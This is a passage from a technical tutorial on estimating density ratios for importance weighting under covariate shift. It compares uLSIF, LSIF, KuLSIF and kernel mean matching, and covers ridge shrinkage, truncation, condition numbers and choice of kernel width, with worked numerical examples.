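\min_{\alpha}\ \tfrac12\alpha^\top\hat H\alpha-\hat h^\top\alpha+\lambda\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_\ell\ge0 .
$$

The bumps are never negative, so nonnegative coefficients keep $\hat w$ nonnegative, as a density ratio must be. The penalty shrinks the coefficients and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The problem is a convex quadratic program. Each coefficient is a piecewise linear function of $\lambda$, so a computer can trace the solutions for every $\lambda$ using only matrix inversions. When Kanamori and colleagues tried this, rounding errors accumulated along the path and made the solutions for small $\lambda$ inaccurate.

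This numerical trouble led them to uLSIF, which drops the constraint and penalises the squares of the coefficients:

$$
\min_{\alpha}\ \tfrac12\alpha^\top\hat H\alpha-\hat h^\top\alpha+\frac\lambda2\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell^2 .
$$

The penalty has to change because, without the constraint, a linear penalty would reward large negative coefficients. Setting the derivative to zero gives a system of $b$ linear equations, whose solution is

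$$
\tilde\alpha=(\hat H+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat h .
$$

Some entries of $\tilde\alpha$ may be negative. The last step of uLSIF sets these to zero and leaves the others as they are.

The closed form needs little computation or memory. With 10,000 source examples and 100 centres, computing $\hat H$ takes about 100 million multiplications and solving the system takes fewer than a million. $\hat H$ takes up 80 kilobytes, while the matrix $K$ in kernel mean matching takes up 800 megabytes. A leave-one-out cross-validation score, which a later section uses to choose $\sigma$ and $\lambda$, adds work of the same order as a single solution. The fitted function can also weight any new input with 100 kernel evaluations, so the bank could weight its newly confirmed fraud cases without refitting.

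### What the ridge penalty does to the weights

For the two-type example, replace the Gaussian bumps by one indicator function per type, equal to 1 for inputs of that type and 0 otherwise. The coefficients are then the weights themselves. With 80 type-A and 20 type-B source examples and a target sample that splits 50 to 50, $\hat H$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.8 and 0.2, the source shares, and $\hat h$ holds the target shares, 0.5 and 0.5. The solution is

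$$
\hat w_A=\frac{0.5}{0.8+\lambda},\qquad \hat w_B=\frac{0.5}{0.2+\lambda}.
$$

As before, the model errs on 4 of the type-A examples and 6 of the type-B examples.

| Ridge penalty $\lambda$ | Weight of type A | Weight of type B | Average weight | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.617 | 2.381 | 0.97 | 16.8% | 17.3% |
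| 0.1 | 0.556 | 1.667 | 0.78 | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.417 | 0.31 | 3.6% | 11.8% |

Without a penalty, uLSIF returns the true weights. With $\lambda=0.1$, the weight of type A falls by 11% and that of type B by a third. The penalty adds 0.1 to each type's source share, which is a much larger proportional change for B, with a share of 0.2, than for A, with a share of 0.8. Inputs that are rare in the source lose the largest proportion of their weight, and here the model errs most on those inputs.

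The penalty pulls the weights towards 0, even though the correct weight is 1 when there is no shift. As $\lambda$ grows, the plain estimate goes to zero however bad the model is. The self-normalised estimate is affected much less, because dividing by the sum of the weights removes the overall shrinkage, but the weights of the two types still shrink by different amounts. Both estimates can be wrong even without a shift. If the target sample also split 80 to 20, the true weights would both be 1, but $\lambda=0.1$ would give 0.889 and 0.667. The plain estimate would be 7.6% and the self-normalised estimate 8.9%, while the true error is 10%.

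If $\hat w$ is modelled as 1 plus a sum of bumps, the ridge penalty acts only on departures from 1, so it shrinks the weights towards 1 instead of 0. In the example with $\lambda=0.1$, the weights become 0.667 and 2, and the plain estimate rises from 12.2% to 14.7%. When the two samples have the same mix, the weights stay at exactly 1.

LSIF's linear penalty distorts the weights differently. It subtracts $\lambda$ from each entry of $\hat h$, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.4/0.2 = 2. The plain estimate is 14.0%. The self-normalised estimate is exactly right, at 17.5%, but only because the two types are equally common in the target. A type with a target share below 0.1 would get zero weight.

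Neither LSIF nor uLSIF forces the weights to average 1, as Enabe and Provasi note. Kernel mean matching uses its sum tolerance to keep the average close to 1. With uLSIF, an average weight far from 1, such as the 0.78 in the table, is a warning that the plain estimate is off by a similar proportion, so the self-normalised estimate is safer.

### Negative coefficients and zero weights

Gaussian bumps can have negative coefficients because they overlap, whereas the indicator functions do not overlap and their coefficients are never negative. Suppose one bump is centred on type A and another on type B, and each has height 1 at its centre and 0.5 at the other type. With $\lambda=0$, the least-squares solution is a coefficient of −0.83 for the bump on A and 2.92 for the bump on B. These coefficients still give the true weights, which are −0.83 + 0.5 × 2.92 ≈ 0.625 for type A and 2.92 − 0.5 × 0.83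 ≈ 2.5 for type B. The bump on B alone would give type A a weight of 1.46, so the bump on A has to be negative to bring that weight down to 0.625.

When uLSIF sets the coefficient of −0.83 to zero, nothing cancels the spillover from the bump on B. The weights become 1.46 for type A and 2.92 for type B, giving a plain estimate of 23.3% and a self-normalised estimate of 13.3%. LSIF imposes the non-negativity constraint during the fit, so it can lower the bump on B to compensate. Its coefficients are 0 and 1.875 and its weights are 0.94 and 1.875, giving a plain estimate of 15.0%. Both methods keep only the bump on B, so type B has exactly twice the weight of type A in each, and the self-normalised estimate is again 13.3%.

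A larger ridge penalty makes negative coefficients less likely. In this example the coefficient of −0.83 rises to zero at $\lambda=0.1$, so truncation changes nothing. Kanamori and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between the uLSIF and LSIF weights that falls as $\lambda$ or the kernel width grows. A larger penalty also increases the shrinkage described above. At $\lambda=0.1$ the weights are 0.75 and 1.5, and the plain estimate is 12.0%.

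Another remedy is to truncate the function instead of the coefficients. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2011), in *Statistical analysis of kernel-based least-squares density-ratio estimation*, use $\max(\hat w(x),0)$ as the weight at $x$. In the example with overlapping bumps, both values of $\hat w$ are positive, so this leaves the true weights unchanged. Truncating the function never increases its squared error, because the true ratio is never negative and raising a negative value to zero brings it closer to the true ratio. Truncating the coefficients has no such guarantee, as the example shows. Truncating the function can still introduce bias in small samples, because it raises some weights and lowers none. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama conjecture that no estimator of a density ratio can be both non-negative and unbiased. Rosenblatt proved the corresponding result for density estimation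 in 1956.

Truncation can also leave too few usable examples. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (Loog, 2021) trained two standard classifiers on 14 public datasets, with weights from uLSIF and other methods. To create a shift, it kept only about a fifth of the data in two quadrants of the plane spanned by the first two principal components, and used the full data as the target. The true weights therefore differ by a factor of about five, and none of them is zero. Even so, uLSIF regularly gave a positive weight to so few examples that the classifiers could not estimate their covariance matrices. This happened on 4 of the 14 datasets with small training sets and on 1 with larger ones.

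Estimating the error of a fixed model doesn't require a covariance matrix, so the calculation would have run on those datasets as long as at least one weight was positive. That makes the failure easier to miss. Examples with zero weight contribute nothing to the estimate, so if only 10 of 200 labelled examples have a positive weight, the estimate uses only those 10 labels. It is therefore worth counting the positive weights before using them. Some zeros are correct, because some source examples are unlike anything in the target.

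The smoothed form of Loog's own method assigns each target input to its nearest source example and weights each source example in proportion to one plus the number of target inputs assigned to it, so no weight can be zero. For training, this beat uLSIF on most of the datasets.

### Kernel mean matching as the gradient of least squares

uLSIF and kernel mean matching look like different methods, one a regression and the other a matching of two averages. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama show how closely they are related by means of a kernelised version of uLSIF, which they call KuLSIF. Instead of 100 bumps, it allows any function in the RKHS, and its penalty is on the size of that function:

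$$
\min_{w}\ \frac1{2n_s}\sum_i w(x_i)^2-\frac1{n_t}\sum_j w(x'_j)+\frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2 .
$$

To see the link, leave out the penalty for a moment and go back to the known distributions. Change $w$ slightly, to $w+\delta v$, where $v$ is any function in the RKHS and $\delta$ is a small number. To first order in $\delta$, the least-squares loss $J$ changes by

$$
\delta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_s[w(x)v(x)]-\mathbb{E}_t[v(x)]\big)=\delta\,\big\langle\, \mathbb{E}_s[w(x)\varphi(x)]-\mu_t,\ v\,\big\rangle .
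$$

The equality uses the reproducing property, by which $v(x)$ is the inner product of $v$ with the feature vector $\varphi(x)$. The left side of the inner product is therefore the gradient of the least-squares loss, and also the reweighted source's kernel mean minus the target's kernel mean. Least squares reduces the loss until this gradient is zero, while kernel mean matching minimises the gradient's length directly.

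In the two-type example with both weights at 1, the gradient is (0.8, 0.2) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.3, −0.3), so a downhill step lowers the weight of type A and raises the weight of type B. The gradient is zero at the true weights.

Both losses are smallest at the true ratio if it belongs to the RKHS. This condition can fail with a Gaussian kernel, whose RKHS contains only bounded functions. For example, the ratio of two normal densities with the same variance and different means is unbounded, so it is not in the RKHS.

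With samples and the penalty, setting the gradient of the KuLSIF objective to zero gives a formula for the estimate at any input $z$:

$$
\hat w(z)=\frac1\lambda\left(\frac1{n_t}\sum_j k(z,x'_j)-\frac1{n_s}\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\,k(z,x_i)\right).
$$

The bracketed term is the smoothed count of target inputs around $z$ minus the smoothed count of reweighted source inputs. Kernel mean matching without limits on the weights makes this gap zero at every source example. KuLSIF leaves a gap of $\lambda\hat w(z)$, so the gap is largest where the weight is largest. For type B with $\lambda=0.1$, the target count is 0.5 and the reweighted source count is 0.2 × 1.667 = 0.333. Dividing the gap of 0.167 by $\lambda$ gives 1.667, the weight in the table.

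Applying the formula at the source examples and solving for their weights gives $(K+n_s\lambda I)^{-1}\kappa$, with the same $K$ and $\kappa$ as in the previous section. Cheng and You give the same formula for kernel mean matching with a small penalty of size $n_s\lambda$ on the squared weights. In the example, $\lambda=0.01$ with 100 source examples gives the same weights as their penalty of 1 did. In this form, the two methods are the same for estimating a fixed model's error, which needs weights only at the source examples.

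The versions people use still differ. Huang and colleagues' program limits large weights with a cap on each weight and a tolerance on their sum, while KuLSIF uses the ridge penalty. KuLSIF also gives a weight for any input, and its objective can be used for cross-validation. But it needs the full $n_s\times n_s$ matrix $K$, so it loses uLSIF's advantage of solving only a small system of equations.

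Researchers have since found similar links elsewhere. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, fit the ratio using a family of discrepancy measures that includes squared error, and obtain the existing estimators as special cases. In causal inference, balancing methods choose weights that make the average characteristics of two groups agree, much as kernel mean matching does. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) treats such methods as a special case of penalised regression on the density ratio. *Generated outcomes as generated regressors* (2026) shows that, for treatments given in several stages, the constrained, penalised and least-squares formulations return the same weights at every stage.

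### Condition numbers and numerical stability

Two objectives can have the same solution but differ greatly in how accurately and quickly a computer can find it. The condition number of a matrix, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures this difficulty. When a system of linear equations has a large condition number, tiny errors in the inputs, including rounding, can cause large errors in the solution. As a rule of thumb, solving a system with condition number $10^{k}$ can lose up to $k$ of the roughly 16 digits of standard arithmetic. Iterative solvers also need more steps when the condition number is large.

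The conditioning of an optimisation problem depends on its matrix of second derivatives. For the quadratic function $f(x)=\frac12x^\top Ax-b^\top x$, this matrix is $A$. Minimising the squared length of the gradient, $\lVert Ax-b\rVert^2$, gives the same solution, but the matrix of second derivatives is then proportional to $A^2$, whose condition number is the square of $A$'s. Kernel mean matching minimises the length of the gradient of the least-squares objective, so its condition number is squared in the same way when it searches for a weight function.

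In 2009, Kanamori and colleagues compared the condition numbers of four objectives. One is a reduced form of KuLSIF, which has the same solution as the original form but better-behaved second derivatives. They drew source and target samples of equal size from ten-dimensional normal distributions, set $\lambda=n_s^{-0.9}$ and averaged over 1,000 runs. With 500 source examples, the condition numbers were as follows.

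| Objective | Matrix of second derivatives | Kernel width 2 | Kernel width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuLSIF, reduced form | $K/n_s+\lambda I$ | 73 | 270 |
| Kernel mean matching, original program | $K$ | 10,000 | 6.5 million |
| KuLSIF, original form | $K^2/n_s+\lambda K$ | 750,000 | 1.7 billion |
| Kernel mean matching for a weight function | $K^3/n_s^2+2\lambda K^2/n_s+\lambda^2K$ | 55 million | 460 billion |

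They also prove that the order in the table holds for any sample. The common claim that least squares is better conditioned than kernel mean matching is therefore true only when comparing matching forms. The original kernel mean matching program is better conditioned than the original form of KuLSIF but worse conditioned than the reduced form.

Running times followed the same pattern. With 6,000 source and 6,000 target examples, an iterative solver took 72 seconds on the reduced form, 108 seconds on the original form of KuLSIF and 1,092 seconds on kernel mean matching for a weight function. Solving the reduced form's linear equations directly took 87 seconds. Kanamori and colleagues did not time Huang and colleagues' program with its cap and sum tolerance, so the 15-fold difference between the fastest and slowest times does not apply to it. A later version, *Computational complexity of kernel-based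 density-ratio estimation* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama, 2012), shows that KuLSIF also has a smaller condition number than other estimators that minimise an average loss over the two samples, such as one based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The ridge penalty keeps the reduced form stable. With a Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues of $K/n_s$ lie between 0 and 1, so adding $\lambda$ limits the condition number to at most $1+1/\lambda$. For 500 examples, $\lambda$ was about 0.0037, which gives a limit of about 270, and the condition number measured at the larger width was right at that limit. By the same reasoning, the condition number of uLSIF's system with 100 bumps is at most $1+100/\lambda$.

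Without the penalty, the smallest eigenvalues of $K$ are very close to zero. They correspond to changes in the weights that hardly alter the objective, such as moving weight from one source example to a near-identical neighbour. This plausibly explains why the three solvers that Wen and colleagues compared produced different weights. Adding $n_s\lambda$ to every eigenvalue makes the objective more sensitive to such changes, so the solvers would have a clear minimum to converge to.

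A penalty can be large enough for stability without distorting the estimate much. With $\lambda=0.0037$, the plain estimate in the two-type example is 17.2% instead of 17.5%. The distortion depends on the size of $\lambda$ relative to the source share of the inputs that matter. If type B made up 0.2% of the source instead of 20%, the same $\lambda$ would cut its weight by about two thirds.

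## Choosing the kernel width, the weight cap and the penalty

Kernel mean matching needs a kernel width $\sigma$, a weight cap $B$ and a sum tolerance $\varepsilon$. uLSIF needs a kernel width, a ridge penalty $\lambda$ and a number of kernel centres. The width needs the most care, because a bad one can undo the correction for the shift without producing an error message or an implausible number.

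### What the kernel width does

Suppose first that the width shrinks towards zero and that no two inputs are identical. The kernel value between any two different inputs then goes to zero, so the matrix $K$ approaches the identity and every $\kappa_i$ goes to zero. The KMM objective reduces to $\frac12\sum_i\beta_i^2$, which is smallest within the sum tolerance when every example has the same weight, $1-\varepsilon$.

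At the other extreme, every pair of inputs has a similarity of 1. All entries of $K$ are then 1, every $\kappa_i$ equals $n_s$, and the objective becomes

$$
\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\Big)^2-n_s\sum_i\beta_i=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i\beta_i-n_s\Big)^2-\tfrac12 n_s^2 .
$$

Only the total weight matters, so any weights that sum to $n_s$ are equally good, and a solver that starts from equal weights leaves them unchanged.

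Just short of that extreme, the kernel is approximately $1-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$. For weights that average 1, the squared distance between the kernel means is approximately the squared distance between the weighted average source input and the average target input, divided by $\sigma^2$. A very wide Gaussian kernel therefore matches the average input and little else. Matching only the average failed in the earlier example, where the source inputs were at −1, 0 and 1 and the target inputs were all at 0, because equal weights already match the average.

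uLSIF also loses the shift when the kernel is very wide. All bumps become flat, and the solution gives each of the $b$ coefficients the value $1/(b+\lambda)$, so every weight equals $b/(b+\lambda)$. With 100 centres and $\lambda=0.1$ that is 0.999. A very narrow kernel has a different effect. The bumps no longer reach any source example, so all the weights go to zero, and the plain estimate goes to zero with them. The weight of the source example closest to a centre shrinks most slowly, so the self-normalised estimate ends up as the loss on that one example.

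If all the weights are equal, the self-normalised estimate is just the source error. In the two-type example that is 10% instead of 17.5%, and a reader who sees 10% both with and without reweighting may well conclude that the shift does no harm.

The estimate moves gradually towards the source error as the kernel widens relative to the distance between type A and type B. The next table shows this for the penalised solution that the two methods share, $(K+n_s\lambda I)^{-1}\kappa$, with $\lambda=0.01$.

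| Width ÷ distance between types | Similarity of A and B | Weight of type A | Weight of type B | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| far below 1 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 2.38 | 16.8% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 2.35 | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 10.2% | 10.3% |

A narrow kernel does no damage here only because all examples of a type are identical, but it would with real inputs. Kanamori and colleagues simulated a source centred on 1 and a target centred on 2, using 200 source and 1,000 target points. The fitted ratio was too peaked at a kernel width of 0.1 and too smooth at 1.0. Cross-validation chose 0.3.

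Using a single width also assumes that the features have similar scales. If one feature is income in dollars and another is age in years, income determines nearly all the distances. *Optimal Estimation of Generalized Average Treatment Effects using Kernel Optimal Matching* (2019), which computes related weights for comparing treated and untreated groups, therefore rescales every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 before computing them.

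### The weight cap and the sum tolerance

The cap $B$ amounts to a guess at the largest density ratio. If it is too low, the inputs most under-represented in the source get too little weight, as worked out earlier for a cap of 2. If it is too high, a few examples can take most of the weight. Huang and colleagues used 1,000, while *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) used 30 on five datasets of molecules, with between 305 and 6,169 labelled examples for the weighting, and did not tune it for each dataset. The aim of *KMM-CP* was conformal prediction, which attaches to each prediction a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. A later section describes a 2026 sweep over $B$.

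With the 2006 settings, 100 weights could sum to at most 190, so the cap of 1,000 had no effect. With a very narrow kernel, every weight falls to 0.1, the lowest average the tolerance allowed, so a source error of 10% gives an unnormalised estimate of 1%. This shrinkage is the main reason to self-normalise KMM weights, as Laghuvarapu and colleagues do.

The formula behind that tolerance, $(\sqrt{n_s}-1)/\sqrt{n_s}$, also loosens as the sample grows, when it should tighten because the average of the true weights settles towards 1. Huang and colleagues' own advice, a tolerance of order $B/\sqrt{n_s}$, does tighten with more data, but it is looser than necessary when the cap is large. It comes from a bound that doesn't use the fact that the true weights have mean 1. With that mean and a cap of $B$, their mean square is at most $B$, so their variance is at most $B-1$. The average of $n_s$ weights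 therefore has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{(B-1)/n_s}$.

| Source examples | 2006 tolerance | $B/\sqrt{n_s}$ for $B=30$ | $\sqrt{(B-1)/n_s}$ for $B=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A tolerance of 1 or more puts no lower limit on the total weight. The last column gives the worst-case standard deviation, so a tolerance of about twice that value would rarely exclude the true weights.

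### The ridge penalty and the number of centres

Raising $\lambda$ shrinks uLSIF's weights, most of all for inputs that are rare in the source, while lowering it lets the weights fit noise in the two samples. The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the number of centres. If $m$ identical bumps cover a type, each needs only $1/m$ of the height, so the fitted weight is the same as for one bump with a penalty of $\lambda/m$. The earlier tables used one bump per type. With 100 centres, 50 on each type, $\lambda=0.1$ acts like 0.002, and the plain estimate is 17.3% instead of 12.2%. A value of $\lambda$ from another study is therefore hard to interpret without the number of centres used there.

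Kanamori and colleagues tune only $\sigma$ and $\lambda$, not the number of centres. A random draw of 100 centres can miss a small cluster. If a cluster makes up 1% of a large target sample, the chance that no centre falls in it is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If that happens and the cluster lies many kernel widths from the rest of the data, its source examples get weights close to zero. For a model that errs on half of that cluster, the plain estimate is then about half a percentage point too low. Redrawing the centres with another random seed shows whether the estimate depends on them.

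### uLSIF's leave-one-out score

uLSIF can use its own objective to choose $\sigma$ and $\lambda$. The value of the objective on the data that produced the fit is no guide, because using the same samples to fit and to judge makes a flexible fit look better than it is. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one source example $x_i$ and one target input $x'_i$, fits the ratio to the rest, and evaluates the objective on the pair it removed. With $\hat w^{(i)}$ for the ratio fitted without pair $i$, and $n$ for the smaller of the two sample sizes, the score is

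$$
\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\tfrac12\,\hat w^{(i)}(x_i)^2-\hat w^{(i)}(x'_i)\Big].
$$

Done literally, this would need $n$ separate fits for every candidate pair of settings. Kanamori and colleagues avoid them with some algebra. Let $u_i$ be the list of the $b$ bump values at $x_i$, and $v_i$ the same list at $x'_i$. Removing the pair changes the two ingredients of the fit to

$$
\hat H^{(i)}=\frac{n_s\hat H-u_iu_i^\top}{n_s-1},\qquad \hat h^{(i)}=\frac{n_t\hat h-v_i}{n_t-1}.
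$$

The new coefficients solve $(\hat H^{(i)}+\lambda I)\,\alpha=\hat h^{(i)}$. Multiplying both sides by $(n_s-1)/n_s$ gives

$$
\Big(M-\frac{u_iu_i^\top}{n_s}\Big)\alpha=\frac{n_s-1}{n_s}\,\hat h^{(i)},\qquad M=\hat H+\frac{\lambda(n_s-1)}{n_s}I .
$$

The matrix $M$ is the same for every $i$. Only the term with $u_i$ changes, and a standard identity, the Sherman-Woodbury-Morrison formula, gives the inverse after such a change:

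$$
\Big(M-\frac{u_iu_i^\top}{n_s}\Big)^{-1}=M^{-1}+\frac{M^{-1}u_iu_i^\top M^{-1}}{n_s-u_i^\top M^{-1}u_i}.
$$

One inversion of a 100 × 100 matrix is therefore enough for all the held-out pairs. The remaining steps are to set negative coefficients to zero, evaluate the fitted ratio at $x_i$ and $x'_i$, and average over the pairs, which gives an exact score. The user repeats the calculation over a grid of widths and penalties and keeps the combination with the lowest score. The R package densratio implements uLSIF, and *A Likelihood-Free Approach to Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2024) is one later study that relies on it.

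Very narrow and very wide kernels both score poorly. A very narrow kernel gives held-out points weights of zero, for a score of 0. A very wide one gives weights of about 1, for a score of about −0.5. In the two-type example the true ratio has an expected score of −0.78, so a reasonable width scores much better than either extreme. If the best score is close to −0.5, the fit is no better than equal weights. There may be no shift, or the kernel may be unable to detect it.

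The guidance for choosing the penalty is weaker. The scores below are for the two-type example with one bump per type, 100 source examples and 100 target inputs, and are averaged over all ways of pairing the samples.

| Ridge penalty $\lambda$ | Leave-one-out score | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.711 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.01 | −0.718 | 16.8% | 17.3% |
| 0.02 | −0.721 | 16.1% | 17.1% |
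| 0.1 | −0.683 | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| 1 | −0.295 | 3.6% | 11.8% |

The score is lowest at $\lambda=0.02$, where the plain estimate is 1.4 points too low. Shrinking the ratio somewhat is sensible because it protects against an unlucky sample, but the score varies by only 0.01 for $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.02. The self-normalised estimate varies much less than the plain one over that range and is safer to report after tuning.

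*Adaptive learning of density ratios in RKHS* (2023) derives a rule for choosing $\lambda$ without cross-validation in penalised estimators such as KuLSIF. In a test on two normal distributions, with penalties spaced by factors of ten, the rule always picked one of the two best values. A constant in the rule needed adjustment because its theoretical value is too rough for practical sample sizes.

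*Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) extends uLSIF by adding a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and estimating $p_t/(\alpha p_t+(1-\alpha)p_s)$. This relative ratio cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weights in the two-type example are 0.65 and 2.17, and the self-normalised estimate is 16.4%. Cross-validation on the squared error again selects $\sigma$ and $\lambda$, but it cannot select $\alpha$, because each $\alpha$ defines a different function to fit, so scores for different values of $\alpha$ are not comparable.

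### A good fit of the ratio is not a good estimate of the error

Kanamori and colleagues present uLSIF's built-in cross-validation as an advantage over kernel mean matching, and it is an advantage for estimating the density ratio. But the cross-validation score, like the objective it estimates, doesn't include the model's losses. Two models evaluated on the same inputs therefore get the same settings and weights, even if one errs mostly on common inputs and the other mostly on rare ones.

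Suppose a third type of input makes up 1% of the source and 2% of the target, and the model gets every example of it wrong. Its correct weight is 2. A fit that gives it a weight of 1 lowers the estimated error by one percentage point, but raises the expected objective by ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005, which is less than the gap between the first two rows of the table. Cross-validation on noisy samples would often miss this increase in the objective.

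We can check directly which settings give the most accurate error estimate only with labelled target data, and with enough of that data we could estimate the error without weights.

### The median-distance rule

For kernel mean matching, the usual choice of width is the median distance between pairs of inputs. Half the pairs then have a similarity above 0.61 and half below, so a typical pair's similarity is not close to 0 or 1. The rule needs no labels and almost no computation. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call it a safe choice in many circumstances but say there is little theory to explain why. Kanamori and colleagues had already objected that it lacks a strong justification.

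Most of the evidence for the median rule comes from a related problem, testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that the squared median distance is roughly twice the total variance of the features and calls the rule a reasonable default. According to *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014), the median grows with the square root of the number of features, and widths that grow more slowly make the test worse at detecting a difference. But that result concerns differences in the average, which a wide kernel captures well. A shift that changes the mix of inputs but not their average needs a narrower kernel.

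In many dimensions, the rule also comes close to the wide extreme. If 64 features are independent and normal with equal variance, distances between pairs of points vary little, and at the median width about two thirds of pairs have similarities between 0.56 and 0.66. Real features depend on one another, which spreads the distances out, but the rule still tends toward the wide extreme.

The rule is also ambiguous about which pairs to count. In the simulation with the source centred on 1 and the target on 2, the median distance between a source and a target point is about 1.0, the width that Kanamori and colleagues found too smooth for uLSIF. The median over all pairs in the pooled sample of 200 source and 1,000 target points is about 0.34, close to the cross-validated width of 0.3. Counting only source-target pairs makes the kernel wider as the two distributions move further apart.

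### Tuning kernel mean matching

KMM computes weights only for the examples it is fitted to, so it has no counterpart to the leave-one-out score. Its objective, the distance between the kernel means, cannot replace that score, because picking the width with the smallest distance would select a kernel that cannot detect the shift. The distance goes to zero as the kernel widens, for any weights that average 1. With a very narrow kernel and weights of 1, the squared distance is about $1/n_s+1/n_t$, or 0.02 for two samples of 100. In the two-type example, the kernel that separates the types gives a squared distance of 0.18 before weighting.

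Researchers have therefore chosen the width in other ways. Huang and colleagues used the same width for the weights as for the classifier they were training, and suggested that separate widths might work better. Laghuvarapu and colleagues start from the median distance between source and target inputs and try 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 times that value. For each width they compute the distance between the two kernel means (the maximum mean discrepancy, MMD), then recompute it for many random splits of the pooled inputs. They keep the width for which the real MMD is the most standard deviations above the mean of the random-split MMDs.

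This selects the width at which the shift is easiest to detect, which rules out kernels that cannot detect it. But the most detectable shift may involve features unrelated to the model's errors. The grid is also coarser than it looks, because two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of $e^{-50}$ when the width is 0.1 times the median. For most pairs, only the three larger widths give a similarity noticeably above zero. The procedure is still clearly better than leaving the width unreported. *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching* gives the order of the sum tolerance for kernel mean matching, but no kernel width or cap value.

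KuLSIF, the close relative of KMM from the previous section, gives a more direct way to choose $\sigma$ and $\lambda$. Kanamori and colleagues derive a closed-form leave-one-out score for it, so one can choose both parameters with that score and then solve the KMM program with the same kernel. This does not tune the cap or the tolerance, and the score still measures only how well the ratio is fitted.

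The labelled losses could also help choose the kernel. Yu and Szepesvári prove that KMM's rate of convergence depends on how regular the function being averaged is, relative to the kernel. To estimate a model's error, the kernel should therefore be one in which the model's expected loss $r(x)$ is smooth, and the source labels carry information about $r(x)$. *Optimal Estimation of Generalized Average Treatment Effects using Kernel Optimal Matching* does something similar for treatment effects. It chooses the kernel settings that make the observed outcomes most probable under a Gaussian process, a probability model for smooth functions. For a fixed model, the losses would replace the outcomes. The weights would then depend slightly on the labels, but tuning on one part of the source data and estimating on the rest avoids this.

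The kernel width can also vary between points. In Cheng and You's experiments, a version of KMM that sets the width from each point's five nearest neighbours mostly performed much like standard KMM.

### Checks on the fitted weights

For any function $u$ of the inputs, the true weights make the average of $w(x)\,u(x)$ over the source equal to the average of $u(x)$ over the target. *Inverse Density as an Inverse Problem* (2013) uses this equality to choose the width and the penalty. The method compares the weighted source averages with the target averages for a set of test functions and selects the settings with the smallest gaps.

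A user can run the same comparison on finished weights. In the two-type example, half the target is of type B. After self-normalising, uLSIF with one bump per type and $\lambda=0.1$ gives type B 43% of the weight, and the kernel five times as wide as the distance between the types gives it 32%. With 100 target inputs, the share of type B among them has a standard error of 5 points, so the 7-point gap could be chance, but the 18-point gap is very unlikely to be.

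The result of tuning depends on the choice of functions. In the 2013 experiments, the individual features were not a rich enough set. The example with inputs at −1, 0 and 1 shows why, because equal weights match the average but nothing else. Squares and products of features, or the shares of examples in a few bins, reveal more mismatches. Functions related to the model's errors, such as its confidence or the shares of its predicted classes, are better still. One can also fit a simple predictor of the loss on part of the source and compare its weighted average on the rest with its average on the target. The gap approximates the quantity that biases the error estimate, to the extent that the predictor is accurate.

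The kernel used to fit the weights is a poor choice for checking them, because the check would miss any differences the kernel ignores. *Improving Function Space Flow Matching with Kernel Optimal Transport* (2026), which uses kernels for a different purpose, recommends the median width and a check on held-out data with a kernel-free measure. KMM allows only part of this check. We can't hold out source examples, but we can fit the weights to half of the target inputs and compare the weighted source feature averages with the averages over the other half.

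Matching the averages is not enough if a few examples carry all the weight, so the comparison of averages should also include the number of positive weights, the largest weight and the effective sample size (defined in the next section). Laghuvarapu and colleagues add the MMD after weighting to the square root of one over the effective sample size. Across weighting methods, this sum ranked the results in nearly the same order as the actual calibration error. The sum is useful for comparing sets of weights computed with different methods or caps, but not with different kernel widths, because the MMD itself changes with the width.

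A user can also test the settings on a problem with a known answer. Huang and colleagues made their test cases by selecting examples with a probability that depended on the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. A user can do the same by splitting the labelled source in half, taking a biased selection from one half as the source and using the whole other half as the target. The target half's labels give the error that the weighted estimate should match. The test is useful only as far as the artificial shift resembles the real one, so it helps to make the selection depend on the features that differ most in deployment.

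Plotting the estimate over a range of kernel widths takes little compute. If the estimated error stays at about 17% over a tenfold range of widths and falls to 10% only for very wide kernels, the choice within that range hardly matters. If it falls steadily from 17% to 10% as the kernel widens, the estimate depends on the width, and it is better to report the range of estimates together with the source error.

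## How sample sizes and uneven weights determine the variance

Even with well-chosen settings, the estimate depends on which 100 labelled examples are drawn. In the two-type example, a typical draw has 6 errors on type B, but 4 or 8 would not be unusual, and each type B error moves the plain estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

### Four parts of the error

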